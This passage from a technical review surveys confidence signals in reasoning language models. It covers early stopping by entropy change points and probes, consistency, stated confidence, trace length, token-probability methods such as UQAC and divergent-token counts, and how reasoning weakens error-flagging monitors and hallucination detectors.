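| Agreement between answers | Breaks in the reasoning | 3.9% |
| Answer confidence | The study's own schedule | 13.9% |
| Answer confidence | Breaks in the reasoning | 28.3% |

Both changes mattered, but confidence mattered more. The probabilities evidently contain information, beyond the answer itself, about whether the model has finished. Repeated answers from one trace are weaker evidence than agreement between separate traces, because they build on the same earlier reasoning and can repeat the same mistake.

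### Detecting a change point

Confidence measured at one point in the reasoning may not last, so Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, accumulate evidence over many measurements. They found that answer entropy typically starts high and then drops abruptly to a low, more stable level. On average, the drop came about a third of the way through the trace on easy problems and just over halfway through on hard ones.

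Their method uses CUSUM, a standard statistical procedure for detecting change. Every 128 tokens, the system forces an answer and computes the average entropy of its tokens, H. From 100 earlier traces, it has estimates of how common each entropy value is before the drop, f₀(H), and after it, f₁(H). It then updates a running score:

S ← max(0, S + log(f₁(H) ÷ f₀(H)))

The model stops when S reaches a threshold h. An entropy reading that is four times as common after the drop as before it adds 1.39 to S. If every reading were like that, reaching the threshold of 35 used for a DeepSeek model would take 26 readings, or about 3,300 tokens. A high-entropy reading lowers S, so a brief dip in entropy has little effect.

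The table averages the results for three models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond.

| | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 64.3% | 13,814 | |
| Change-point method | 63.1% | 12,413 | 10% |
| DEER | 59.8% | 12,558 | 9% |
| Dynasor | 58.7% | 12,608 | 9% |

The change-point method used fewer tokens than full reasoning but scored 1.3 percentage points lower. The abstract gives a token reduction of 11.1%, but the average token counts imply about 10%. On AIME 2025, the method reduced the average time per problem from 504 to 419 seconds, compared with 460 for DEER and 492 for Dynasor. These times include the extra readings.

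The savings were probably small because the thresholds were high. At the average rate S rises after the drop, DeepSeek would continue for about 40 readings (roughly 5,000 tokens) and Qwen3 4B for about 95 (roughly 12,000 tokens). Xu and colleagues chose this delay because accuracy keeps improving for some time after entropy falls.

DEER did much worse here than in Mo and colleagues' test. The two studies shared only one model and used mostly different questions, and Mo and colleagues selected DEER's threshold from 14 candidates on their development data. Neither result shows how DEER would perform on a new task with an untested threshold. The table leaves out Entropy After Think, so it can't show which of the two entropy methods is better.

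The change-point method detects when an answer has settled, whether or not it is right. On AIME 2025, the DeepSeek traces that settled on a wrong answer averaged 19,210 tokens with full reasoning and 15,285 with early stopping. Stopping early did not lower accuracy in these cases, since the model would have been wrong anyway. But a user who took the stop as a sign of correctness would have accepted all of these wrong answers.

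### Learning when to stop

Developers can also train a probe to recognize when further reasoning is unlikely to help. Boppana and colleagues' probes can guide early stopping in a similar way. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's activations over each reasoning step and trained linear probes on these averages. They used separate calibration questions to choose a stopping threshold that limits the risk of stopping too soon. The statistical guarantee on this risk applies only if new questions resemble the calibration questions.

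On 50 held-out questions from the same dataset, the probes cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% with little effect on accuracy. On three other datasets, the largest reduction was about 20%, and in the worst case the method was only as efficient as a fixed token limit.

Wu and colleagues compared a correctness probe, which predicts whether the current answer is right, with a consistency probe, which predicts whether it matches the answer the model would give after full reasoning. The correctness probe was overconfident, which they attribute to questions the model could never solve. The consistency probe was better calibrated, worked better on new datasets, and needed no answer key for training. However, it counts a wrong answer as a success if the model would still give that answer after full reasoning.

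Thresholds may not carry over between models. When *TERMINATOR* (2026) retrained these probes on newer models, the Qwen3 models needed lower thresholds than the Ministral 3 models because Qwen3's probe scores were systematically lower. A threshold set for Ministral 3 would therefore make Qwen3 reason for longer than necessary.

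## Which confidence measures work after the model has reasoned?

After a model has reasoned, agreement between several traces usually predicts whether an answer is right better than the answer token's probability in one trace. Large reasoning models can also state fairly informative confidence levels, and the length of a trace helps predict correctness too. But none of these measures reliably detects a mistake that the model makes every time.

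The measures differ in the information they use, the compute they need, and whether they estimate the model's chance of answering the question correctly or the chance that a particular answer is correct.

| Measure | What it observes | Extra cost | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | How well the answer fits one trace | Almost none, but needs token probabilities | Whether this answer is right |
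| Consistency | The final answers of several traces | Several full traces | How often the model gives this answer |
| Verbalized confidence | Everything the model has read and written so far | A few tokens | Success on the question if stated before reasoning, or whether this answer is right if stated after it |
| Trace length | The number of tokens in one trace | None | Only a ranking, which reflects both the question and the trace |
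| Attention chain | The probabilities of the answer and a few tokens that led to it | A few parallel passes through the model | Roughly how often the model gives this answer |
| Divergent tokens | Places where two models disagree about a trace's next token | One pass by each extra model | Whether this answer is right |

### What consistency can and can't detect

Consistency compares the final answers of several traces, so it detects disagreement that a single run does not show, such as the 60/40 split described earlier. This is probably why it held up better than answer probability in Welch and colleagues' tests.

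A small sample of traces gives only a rough estimate. If the true share is 0.6, the standard error is 0.15 with ten traces and 0.22 with five. Consistency is also biased upward, because it counts whichever answer is most common in the sample. For a model evenly split between two answers, consistency averages 0.62 with ten traces and 0.69 with five.

Even five samples can help. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, tested nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. One of their baselines averaged the answer's probability over five sampled responses. Its AUROC was 0.66 on GSM8K, 0.80 on MATH and 0.80 on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The answer's probability after a single trace had AUROCs of 0.61, 0.74 and 0.66. (The five-sample results for MATH and BBH are identical down to the error margin, so one of them may be a copying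 error.)

But consistency can't detect an error that all the traces share. If every trace on the average-speed problem wrongly uses the plain average, consistency will be 1.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. For 85 of them, all its traces agree, but 10 of those answers are wrong. The other 15 answers are also wrong and have a consistency of 0.6. Accepting only answers with a consistency of at least 0.9 lowers the error rate from 25% to 12% (10 of 85). Sampling more traces won't lower the error rate further.

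### Does reasoning improve verbalized confidence?

Two studies found that reasoning makes a model's stated confidence more informative. A third found that more reasoning makes models more confident in their mistakes, though this conflicts with the other two findings less than it appears to.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They asked it 270 questions without answer options, taken from five datasets and mostly about facts or mathematics. They cut the reasoning off at a set number of tokens, or added "Wait" to keep it going if the model would have stopped sooner. The model then gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

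Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence was barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. On factual questions, AUROC improved even though accuracy did not, so better answers can't fully explain the gain.

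Podolak and Verma also compared stated confidence with semantic entropy. To calculate it, they sampled ten direct answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the entropy of the group sizes. Together, the ten answers used about as many tokens as one answer with a short reasoning trace.

| | Facts: accuracy | Facts: AUROC | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
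| Stated confidence, about 220 tokens of reasoning | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy of ten direct answers | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

For the same number of tokens, reasoning gave more right answers, but the semantic entropy of sampled direct answers was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUROCs were computed on different answers, though. Semantic entropy predicted whether the most common direct answer was right, and it might be less useful for judging an answer the model reached by reasoning.

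The reasoning trace contains useful information about the model's uncertainty. Podolak and Verma gave only the trace to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which predicted errors almost as well as the stated confidence did (an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.851). They conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty and must explore alternatives in writing first. That conclusion is too strong, because semantic entropy predicted errors well using only direct answers. The model's answer probabilities must therefore have contained the information before any reasoning, even though the model couldn't produce a stated confidence that reflected it.

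Yoon and colleagues used larger question sets and three metrics, and found that reasoning models stated better-calibrated confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, the same DeepSeek model had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for its non-reasoning counterpart, although their accuracy was nearly equal. Its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.782 compared with 0.769. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, AUROC was 0.537 for the reasoning model and 0.522 for the other, so neither model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. The count of 33 may be slightly off, because the published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical in every column.

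In one experiment, the DeepSeek model answered again using edited versions of its reasoning traces, to test which parts of the reasoning mattered. Removing detours and alternatives raised ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161 and lowered AUROC from 0.782 to 0.734. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" also raised ECE, to 0.109, but improved AUROC to 0.837. Without these phrases, the model nearly always stated a confidence of either 95% or 65%. This made it overconfident, but the two levels separated right from wrong answers well.

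*Reasoning about Uncertainty* found the opposite trend on some questions when it varied the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini between low, medium and high. On GPQA, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%, averaged over the two models. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose much more. Higher effort also made a model more confident on questions it got wrong at every level.

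The different metrics and question sets can explain much of this. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at low effort, with an average confidence of 0.85 when right and 0.80 when wrong. At high effort it gets 70 right, with averages of 0.95 and 0.85. If its confidence on the 30 questions it still gets wrong also averaged 0.80 at low effort, it has become more confident in those wrong answers. But the gap between average confidence and accuracy has narrowed slightly, from 0.23 to 0.22, and the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers has doubled, from 0.05 to 0.10.

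The studies also started from different amounts of reasoning. Podolak and Verma saw most of their improvement between no reasoning and a few hundred tokens, while *Reasoning about Uncertainty* compared low effort with high effort. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" after a trace had ended, calibration did not reliably improve. Reasoning may therefore improve stated confidence up to a point, after which further reasoning helps little or makes it worse.

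The disagreement is hardest to resolve on SimpleQA. Podolak and Verma found that ranking improved on their factual questions as a group, which included some from SimpleQA. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* reports only calibration errors, so we can't tell from its results whether ranking improved too. Measuring AUROC at each effort level would help settle this.

The usefulness of stated confidence also depends on the model's size and training. It was a poor signal in the small models that Li, Qiang and colleagues tested, with AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.58. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can make it worse. When Finlay and colleagues trained two models this way on mathematics, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.644 to 0.502 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.609 to 0.528 in the 30-billion-parameter one.

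Reviewing the reasoning may improve calibration, but not for every model. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* had models reread a reasoning trace in a new session, look for flaws and give a new confidence level. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude more overconfident.

### Trace length

Reasoning models tend to write longer traces when their answers are wrong. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) used trace length as a confidence score, counting shorter traces as more confident. They tested four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion on ten datasets.

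Averaged over datasets and prompts, trace length had an AUROC within two or three points of that of verbalized confidence (on a scale of 0 to 100). Using length requires no token probabilities or change to the prompt. Trace length was much less useful in the models these reasoning models were built from, so the signal seems to come from reasoning training.

The two scores also complement each other. Devic and colleagues rescaled each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then added them with equal weight. For the 32-billion-parameter models, this sum gave the best ranking in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt.

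Trace length may predict correctness because hard questions need longer traces. To test this, the researchers grouped 10,000 mathematics problems by GPT-4o's difficulty ratings. Length still predicted correctness better than chance within each group. However, the ratings may not reflect what makes a problem hard for a particular model, so difficulty could still explain part of the effect.

Another possible cause is GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. It divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, which encourages models to make wrong answers longer. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that removes this division. Average AUROC for length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant, so the effect doesn't require the division. But both gains are small, and the AUROC of verbalized confidence fell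 from 0.618 to 0.559 with GRPO and to 0.569 with the variant.

Devic and colleagues favor the explanation that longer traces contain more words such as "maybe" and "Alternatively", where the next-token distribution tends to have high entropy. For one model, counting occurrences of the 50 highest-entropy tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. Counting only the best token for each dataset, usually "maybe", gave 0.724, although choosing it required knowing which answers were right. They call these high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" but, unlike Bigelow and colleagues, did not test whether replacing them changes the answer.

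Trace length ranks answers but doesn't give probabilities, so choosing a threshold requires labeled examples. Its AUROC tended to fall on problems the models usually got wrong. All the models came from the Qwen family, so the signal may be weaker in other families.

### Repairing the token probabilities

The product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response depends heavily on the response's length. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.00004 for 1,000. The product can rank answers well when wrong answers are longer, but it can't be used as the probability that an answer is right.

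Li, Qiang and colleagues tried to keep only the tokens that matter. Their method, UQAC, approximates the model's average probability of an answer over all possible traces, using only one trace:

1. Start from the answer and use the model's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each earlier token, to select up to three influential tokens in the reasoning.
2. Repeat from those tokens, working backward until the search finds no new ones. The tokens it has found form an "attention chain".
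3. Keep up to ten tokens from the chain that are most similar to the answer, as measured by the model's outputs at those positions.
4. Multiply their probabilities by the answer's probability. Then do the same with one token at a time replaced by any alternative that has a probability above 0.01, and add up the results.

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.99 and the trace's key tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. Before any alternatives are added, their product is 0.68, so the uncertainty in the reasoning now lowers the score. Step 4 usually involves about seven combinations. It is only a rough substitute for sampling, because it changes a token but keeps the rest of the trace fixed, and a model that had generated a different token might have continued differently.

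The table compares the methods, averaged over the nine models.

| | GSM8K: AUROC / ECE | MATH: AUROC / ECE | BBH: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability after one trace | 0.61 / 0.48 | 0.74 / 0.44 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| Average over five samples | 0.66 / 0.29 | 0.80 / 0.16 | 0.80 / 0.32 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.55 / 0.43 | 0.57 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.40 |
| UQAC | 0.61 / 0.34 | 0.70 / 0.26 | 0.67 / 0.24 |

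UQAC had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the answer's probability, but it ranked answers no better on GSM8K and BBH, and worse on MATH. It also requires access to the model's attention weights.

Li, Qiang and colleagues calculated the ECEs on samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On such a sample, a score that is always 0.5 has a perfect ECE of zero, and one that is always 1 has an ECE of 0.5. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and always reports a confidence of 0.9. Its ECE is zero on the full set, but 0.4 on a sample of 100 right and 100 wrong answers. UQAC's lower ECE therefore shows that its scores are less extreme, but it does not show that they match the model's real accuracy. Balancing the sample does not bias AUROC in this way.

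Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, questioned whether UQAC's improvement comes from the token probabilities at all. They kept the tokens UQAC selected but replaced each one's probability with the average token probability of the whole trace. ECE generally improved. In the Qwen2.5 models, it usually improved even when they used the same constant for every trace, so only the number of selected tokens varied between traces.

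They therefore proposed counting tokens directly. Their method, Divergent Token Confidence, has a second model read the finished trace and predict each next token. At each position, it measures how far apart the two models' distributions P and Q are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = H((P + Q) / 2) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

If the first model gives "add" a probability of 0.9 and "average" 0.1, and the second model reverses them, the divergence is 0.53 bits. This just exceeds the threshold of 0.50 that the researchers used for Qwen2.5, so the token counts as divergent. With m divergent tokens, the simplest score is:

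confidence = 0.95 − 0.09m, with a minimum of 0.05

A trace with three divergent tokens scores 0.68, and one with ten or more scores 0.05. Another version raises the trace's average token probability to the power m + 4. The table gives averages over eight models and four mathematics datasets, again with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.424 | 0.727 |
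| Verbalized confidence | 0.350 | 0.735 |
| UQAC | 0.308 | 0.616 |
| Divergent-token count | 0.130 | 0.753 |
| Count combined with average probability | 0.132 | 0.808 |
| Separate model trained to grade reasoning steps | 0.181 | 0.904 |

The combined score improved ranking as well as ECE. This is stronger evidence than a lower ECE alone, because a formula that spreads its scores between 0.05 and 0.95 tends to have a low ECE when exactly half the answers are right. The models' actual accuracy ranged from 9% to 89%, and the study did not report calibration at those rates. It also compared the combined score with a version of UQAC that Li, Qiang and colleagues had found to be less well calibrated than their other versions. The trained grader ranked answers best by a wide margin.

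Divergent tokens can also help when a model's probabilities are unavailable. Li, Liu and colleagues counted them in DeepSeek-V3.2's written reasoning by comparing the predictions of two small Qwen2.5 models. The count had a much lower ECE than DeepSeek's stated confidence but often ranked answers worse. Combining the two measures worked better. On AIME 2024, with one of the prompts, the combination had an ECE of 0.063, compared with 0.408 for stated confidence alone, while AUROC stayed at about 0.86.

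Asking DeepSeek for its confidence also lowered its average accuracy on four mathematics contests, from 57.5% with an ordinary reasoning prompt to between 44.9% and 51.5%, depending on the confidence prompt. Counting divergent tokens doesn't affect the answer, because the other models process the trace only after it is finished.

A second model might also detect an error that all the first model's traces share, which consistency can't do, but the study did not test this. In most of its experiments with known probabilities, the second model was a smaller one from the same family, which may well make the same mistakes. The method has also been tried only on mathematics, and each model family needs its own threshold.

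### Confidence before and after reasoning

CALIBER, a method by Finlay and colleagues, trains a model to state its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers, with a different target each time.

In training, the model attempts each question 32 times. If s is the share of right answers and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the confidence rewards for each attempt are:

reward before reasoning = 1 − (first confidence − s)²

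reward after answering = 1 − (second confidence − c)²

The model also gets rewards for answering correctly and using the required format. Without the reward for correctness, it could earn a high score by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

In the earlier example where six of ten attempts at the average-speed problem are right, the best first confidence is 0.6 every time. If the model outputs 0.6 again after each answer, the average squared error of this second confidence is 0.24. If it detects signs of mistakes in the bad traces, it might output 0.9 after right answers and 0.2 after wrong ones, which lowers the average squared error to 0.022.

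In one of the study's examples, the 7-billion-parameter model became less confident after its reasoning exposed a problem. The model had to work out how many people each person with the flu infects per round, given that one person starts with it and 196 people have had it after two rounds. Its initial confidence was 0.80. It set up the wrong equation, 1 + x + x² = 196, and found that no whole number solves it. It answered 14 anyway but lowered its confidence to 0.30. (The right equation is (1 + x)² = 196, which gives 13.) Even if every trace made this mistake and consistency were 1, the second confidence score could still be low.

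On BigMathDigits, a set of mathematics problems with numerical answers, CALIBER's second score had an ECE of 0.028 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 52.5% lower than the 0.059 of the best method with a single confidence score. Its AUROC was 0.806, against 0.793 for the best alternative. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the ECE was almost the same, at 0.022 compared with 0.023. The researchers used these same test questions to choose which version of each trained model to report, so all the methods may look better than they would on new questions.

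To test whether each score needs its own target, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two. The table shows the ECE of the second score.

| | 7B, matched | 7B, swapped | 30B, matched | 30B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| GPQA | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| SimpleQA | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

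Swapping the targets improved calibration slightly for the smaller model on the kind of problem it had trained on, but worsened it in every other case. This supports matching each score to its own target, especially for unfamiliar questions. The 30B comparison may be less reliable because, according to the paper, the first training stage lasted 400 steps for the swapped version and 100 for the matched one.

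We can learn little about the first score from these results, because the study measured calibration only for the second. The average first scores suggest a serious problem on unfamiliar questions. The 30-billion-parameter model answered only about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, but its first score averaged 0.878 on questions it later got right and 0.876 on those it got wrong. Its second score averaged 0.534 and 0.443 on the same two groups, which was lower but still far too high.

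## What can a monitor learn from these signals?

A monitor can use first-token uncertainty scores to choose which answers to check, because models are wrong more often when the scores are high. The scores usually predict errors less well after chain-of-thought reasoning, and a threshold chosen for direct answers can then miss most of the errors. The scores also miss wrong answers that have low uncertainty.

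### Counting alarms and misses

A monitor is a program that scores the model's confidence in each answer and flags answers that score below a threshold. The system can then withhold the flagged answer (abstention), look for more evidence, or send the answer to a person for review.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 direct answers, of which 200 are wrong. A monitor flags every answer whose first token has a probability below 0.8, which catches 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones. It flags 120 wrong answers and 120 right ones, and misses 80 wrong answers. The error rate among the 760 unflagged answers is 10.5%, about half the original 20%, but half of the flagged answers that reviewers check are right.

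The same monitor is less efficient when errors are rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, it would raise 30 true alarms and about 143 false ones, so reviewers would find an error in about one in six flagged answers.

### Why the threshold has to change

Now suppose the model reasons first and makes only 120 mistakes. Reasoning also raises most of its answer probabilities close to 1, so only 10% of the wrong answers and 2.5% of the right ones still fall below 0.8.

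| Hypothetical monitor | Errors | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, threshold 0.8 | 200 | 120 | 120 | 80 |
| Reasoned answers, threshold 0.8 | 120 | 12 | 22 | 108 |
| Reasoned answers, new threshold | 120 | 72 | 264 | 48 |

With the old threshold, the monitor misses more errors than before, even though the model makes fewer. A new threshold, chosen using labeled examples of reasoned answers, can catch 60% of the errors again. But if reasoning has also made the ranking worse, the new threshold also raises more false alarms. In the last row, the monitor flags 30% of the right answers.

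Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found both changes. Using ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, they compared direct answers with answers given after a prompt to think step by step, and measured how well the probability of the answer letter separated right answers from wrong ones.

| | Accuracy, direct → reasoned | AUROC, direct → reasoned |
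|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 97.7% | 0.860 → 0.774 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | 0.800 → 0.761 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% → 87.9% | 0.782 → 0.702 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B, MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | 0.718 → 0.642 |

For the DeepSeek model on ARC-Challenge, reasoning lowered the average entropy over the answer options by 93%. Wrong direct answers tended to get lower probabilities, but after reasoning, wrong answers got probabilities about as high as answers in general.

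The Llama accuracies are surprisingly high. Fu and colleagues' results imply that the same model gets about 72% of MMLU questions right after reasoning, so the setups must differ somehow. As in Welch and colleagues' MathVista test, AUROC may have fallen partly because reasoning corrects the less certain answers. Whatever the cause, the remaining errors are harder to detect.

### Which detectors weaken?

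Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors of hallucinations, meaning here wrong or unsupported answers. They used four models, three prompts that ask for reasoning, three sets of factual questions, and a set of news articles to summarize. The table shows how often a detector's AUROC fell when the model reasoned, as calculated from the paper's results. It also gives Llama 3.1 8B as an example.

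| Detector | What it uses | Comparisons where AUROC fell | PopQA, direct → reasoned | TriviaQA, direct → reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized certainty | The model's stated confidence | 78% | 0.768 → 0.651 | 0.644 → 0.594 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | The model's judgment of whether other samples support the answer | 71% | 0.653 → 0.544 | 0.772 → 0.693 |
| Sharpness | Token probabilities adjusted by internal activations | 71% | 0.754 → 0.726 | 0.753 → 0.695 |
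| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 67% | 0.754 → 0.729 | 0.756 → 0.699 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | Contradictions between 20 samples | 58% | 0.629 → 0.694 | 0.822 → 0.779 |
| Hidden score | Internal activations for one response | 55% | 0.665 → 0.634 | 0.594 → 0.572 |
| EigenScore | How much the activations differ between 15 samples | 50% | 0.708 → 0.730 | 0.704 → 0.676 |
| Attention score | Attention patterns for one response | 43% | 0.576 → 0.606 | 0.551 → 0.569 |

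Detectors that ask the model to evaluate itself weakened most often. In one example, the model named the wrong film as the actor Walter Matthau's first. After reasoning, its stated certainty in that answer rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Sampling still produced the right film in 3 of 15 samples for one detector and 1 of 20 for another.

The two detectors that compare samples held up better, as consistency did in Welch and colleagues' tests. But they did not always improve, and both became weaker for Llama on TriviaQA. The attention score got worse least often, but it was already a poor detector.

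AUROC fell in 440 of the 726 comparisons (about 61%) in Cheng and colleagues' tables. They count 768 comparisons, but the tables have no verbalized certainty results for the DeepSeek model or for summaries. Excluding verbalized certainty, declines were slightly more common for summaries (65%) than for the three question sets (55% to 59%).

The result also depends on how the researchers graded the answers. Among the seven detectors tested on every dataset, reasoning lowered AUROC in 66% of comparisons when answers were graded by matching text, but in only 53% when they were graded by meaning. If reasoning made no difference, we would expect about 50%. The two grading methods sometimes disagreed widely. On one question set, reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 30% to 37% by text matching and from 40% to 77% by meaning, so one of the methods probably mislabeled many answers.

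Step-by-step reasoning also clearly improved some results. It raised the AUROC of EigenScore from 0.658 to 0.802 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on PopQA when answers were judged by meaning. A monitor therefore needs testing on the model, prompt and task it will be used for.

### Looking for peaks in uncertainty

Averaging entropy over many tokens can hide high uncertainty at a single token. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and the model is unsure about only one digit. If that token has an entropy of 2.0 and the others have 0.05 each, the average is 0.15. The average over four consecutive tokens that include the digit is 0.54.

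Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a score that preserves such peaks. It uses the entropy at each token and the surprisal, which is the negative log probability of the token the model wrote:

risk = 0.4D + 0.4M + 0.2L

confidence = e^(−risk)

D is an average entropy weighted toward early tokens, M is the highest entropy over any four consecutive tokens, and L is the total surprisal divided by the fourth root of the answer's length. Computing the score requires no extra samples. A second version, TRACE+, uses labeled examples to fit a logistic regression that turns similar features into a probability that the answer is right.

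The size of the peaks can help identify wrong answers when average risk doesn't. Among answers with moderate average risk, those with small peaks were wrong 59% of the time and those with large peaks 84%, although the two groups had nearly the same average risk (0.178 and 0.189, respectively).

The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B on questions in several languages (MLQA), arithmetic problems (SVAMP), factual questions (TriviaQA), and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

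| | MLQA | SVAMP | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 0.580 | 0.721 | 0.806 | 0.590 | 0.674 |
| Whole-answer probability | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.811 | 0.619 | 0.758 |
| TRACE | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.835 | 0.641 | 0.772 |
| TRACE+ | 0.803 | 0.864 | 0.847 | 0.654 | 0.792 |

On TriviaQA, the first token did almost as well as the whole answer, which fits Gabriel and Wang's results on short factual questions. It did much worse on MLQA. This baseline may have been at a disadvantage because it used the first token the model generated, whether or not that token was part of the answer's content.

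TRACE+ also lowered the average Brier score to 0.137, from 0.149 for whole-answer probability. But much of its advantage seems to come from answer length, one of its features. Without length, its AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.757, about the same as whole-answer probability. Removing the local entropy features lowered AUROC by only 0.006, and removing the local surprisal features made no difference. This doesn't prove that peaks are unimportant, because the features overlap.

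TRACE+ probabilities did not carry over well to new tasks. When Xu, Peng and colleagues fitted TRACE+ on the other three tasks and tested it on MLQA, its AUROC was still 0.814, but its Brier score was 0.347, worse than the 0.25 for always reporting 0.5. TRACE+ was also much better at detecting wrong numbers (an AUROC of 0.927) than false factual claims (0.607). They recommend combining it with retrieval, multiple samples or outside verification, because a factual error may cause little uncertainty at any token. They did not compare direct and reasoned answers, so it is unclear how much reasoning would affect TRACE's performance.

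### Entropy over the reasoning and the answer

In Raghu and Pandev's tests of vision-language models, entropy averaged over the full response was a more reliable sign of error than entropy in the answer segment. Their detailed results show significantly higher answer entropy for wrong answers in three of the nine model-dataset combinations. Their main text highlights only one significant combination, GLM-4.6V-Flash on HallusionBench, a set of questions with misleading images. In that combination, wrong answers had lower entropy than right ones, averaging 0.055 bits per token compared with 0.096. A monitor that flagged uncertain answers there would have tended to flag right answers more than wrong ones.

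When simple classifiers were trained on one dataset and tested on another, full-response entropy beat answer entropy in 16 of 18 combinations of model and datasets, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.85. This shows that the ranking carries over to other datasets, but a threshold may not. For the smallest model, right answers to expert-level questions had an average entropy of 0.582, slightly higher than the 0.576 for wrong answers to mathematics problems. A threshold that worked for mathematics could therefore flag most of the right answers to the expert-level questions.

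Entropy also doesn't show whether the model used the image. In one pair of similar questions about maps, a wrong answer had a confidence of 87.2% and a right one 90.2%, although the model attended much less to the image when it gave the wrong answer. Raghu and Pandev therefore took the answers that passed the entropy test and rejected the 5% with the least attention to the image during the reasoning. They then loosened the entropy threshold so that the system still answered 90% of the questions.

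This helped in 6 of the 18 combinations and hurt in 12. It lowered the error rate by up to 1.9 percentage points on the expert questions but raised it by up to 1.9 points on mathematics. Once a model has read the numbers from a diagram, it may no longer need the image, so low attention to it isn't necessarily a bad sign. A monitor would have to take the type of question into account.

### Training a model to mark its doubts

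Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write `<uncertain>` wherever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A monitor can search for this marker. Unlike CALIBER's two confidence scores, the marker can also show which step was in doubt while there is still time to look something up.

The reinforcement learning used these rewards, with a further penalty for writing the marker more than twice:

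| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected reward is 3.5p with a marker and 7p − 2 without one. The marker raises the expected reward only when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. Even a model that estimated p perfectly would therefore leave an answer unmarked if it had a 40% chance of being wrong. A developer who wanted the model to mark such answers would have to change the rewards.

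On 1,100 held-out questions, the trained model's answers divided as follows:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| Wrong answer | 14.4% | 38.5% |

The marker appeared with 73% of the wrong answers, but also with 41% of the right ones. About a third of the answers without a marker were wrong. Before training, when a prompt asked for the marker, it appeared with only 39% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones. The marker therefore flagged more errors after training partly because the model used it more often, on right answers as well as wrong ones.

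Some false alarms concerned trivial points. The model correctly answered that England last won the World Cup in 1966, but marked doubt about how to interpret the question. But when asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, it answered "golf" instead of water polo, in a single step and without marking any doubt.

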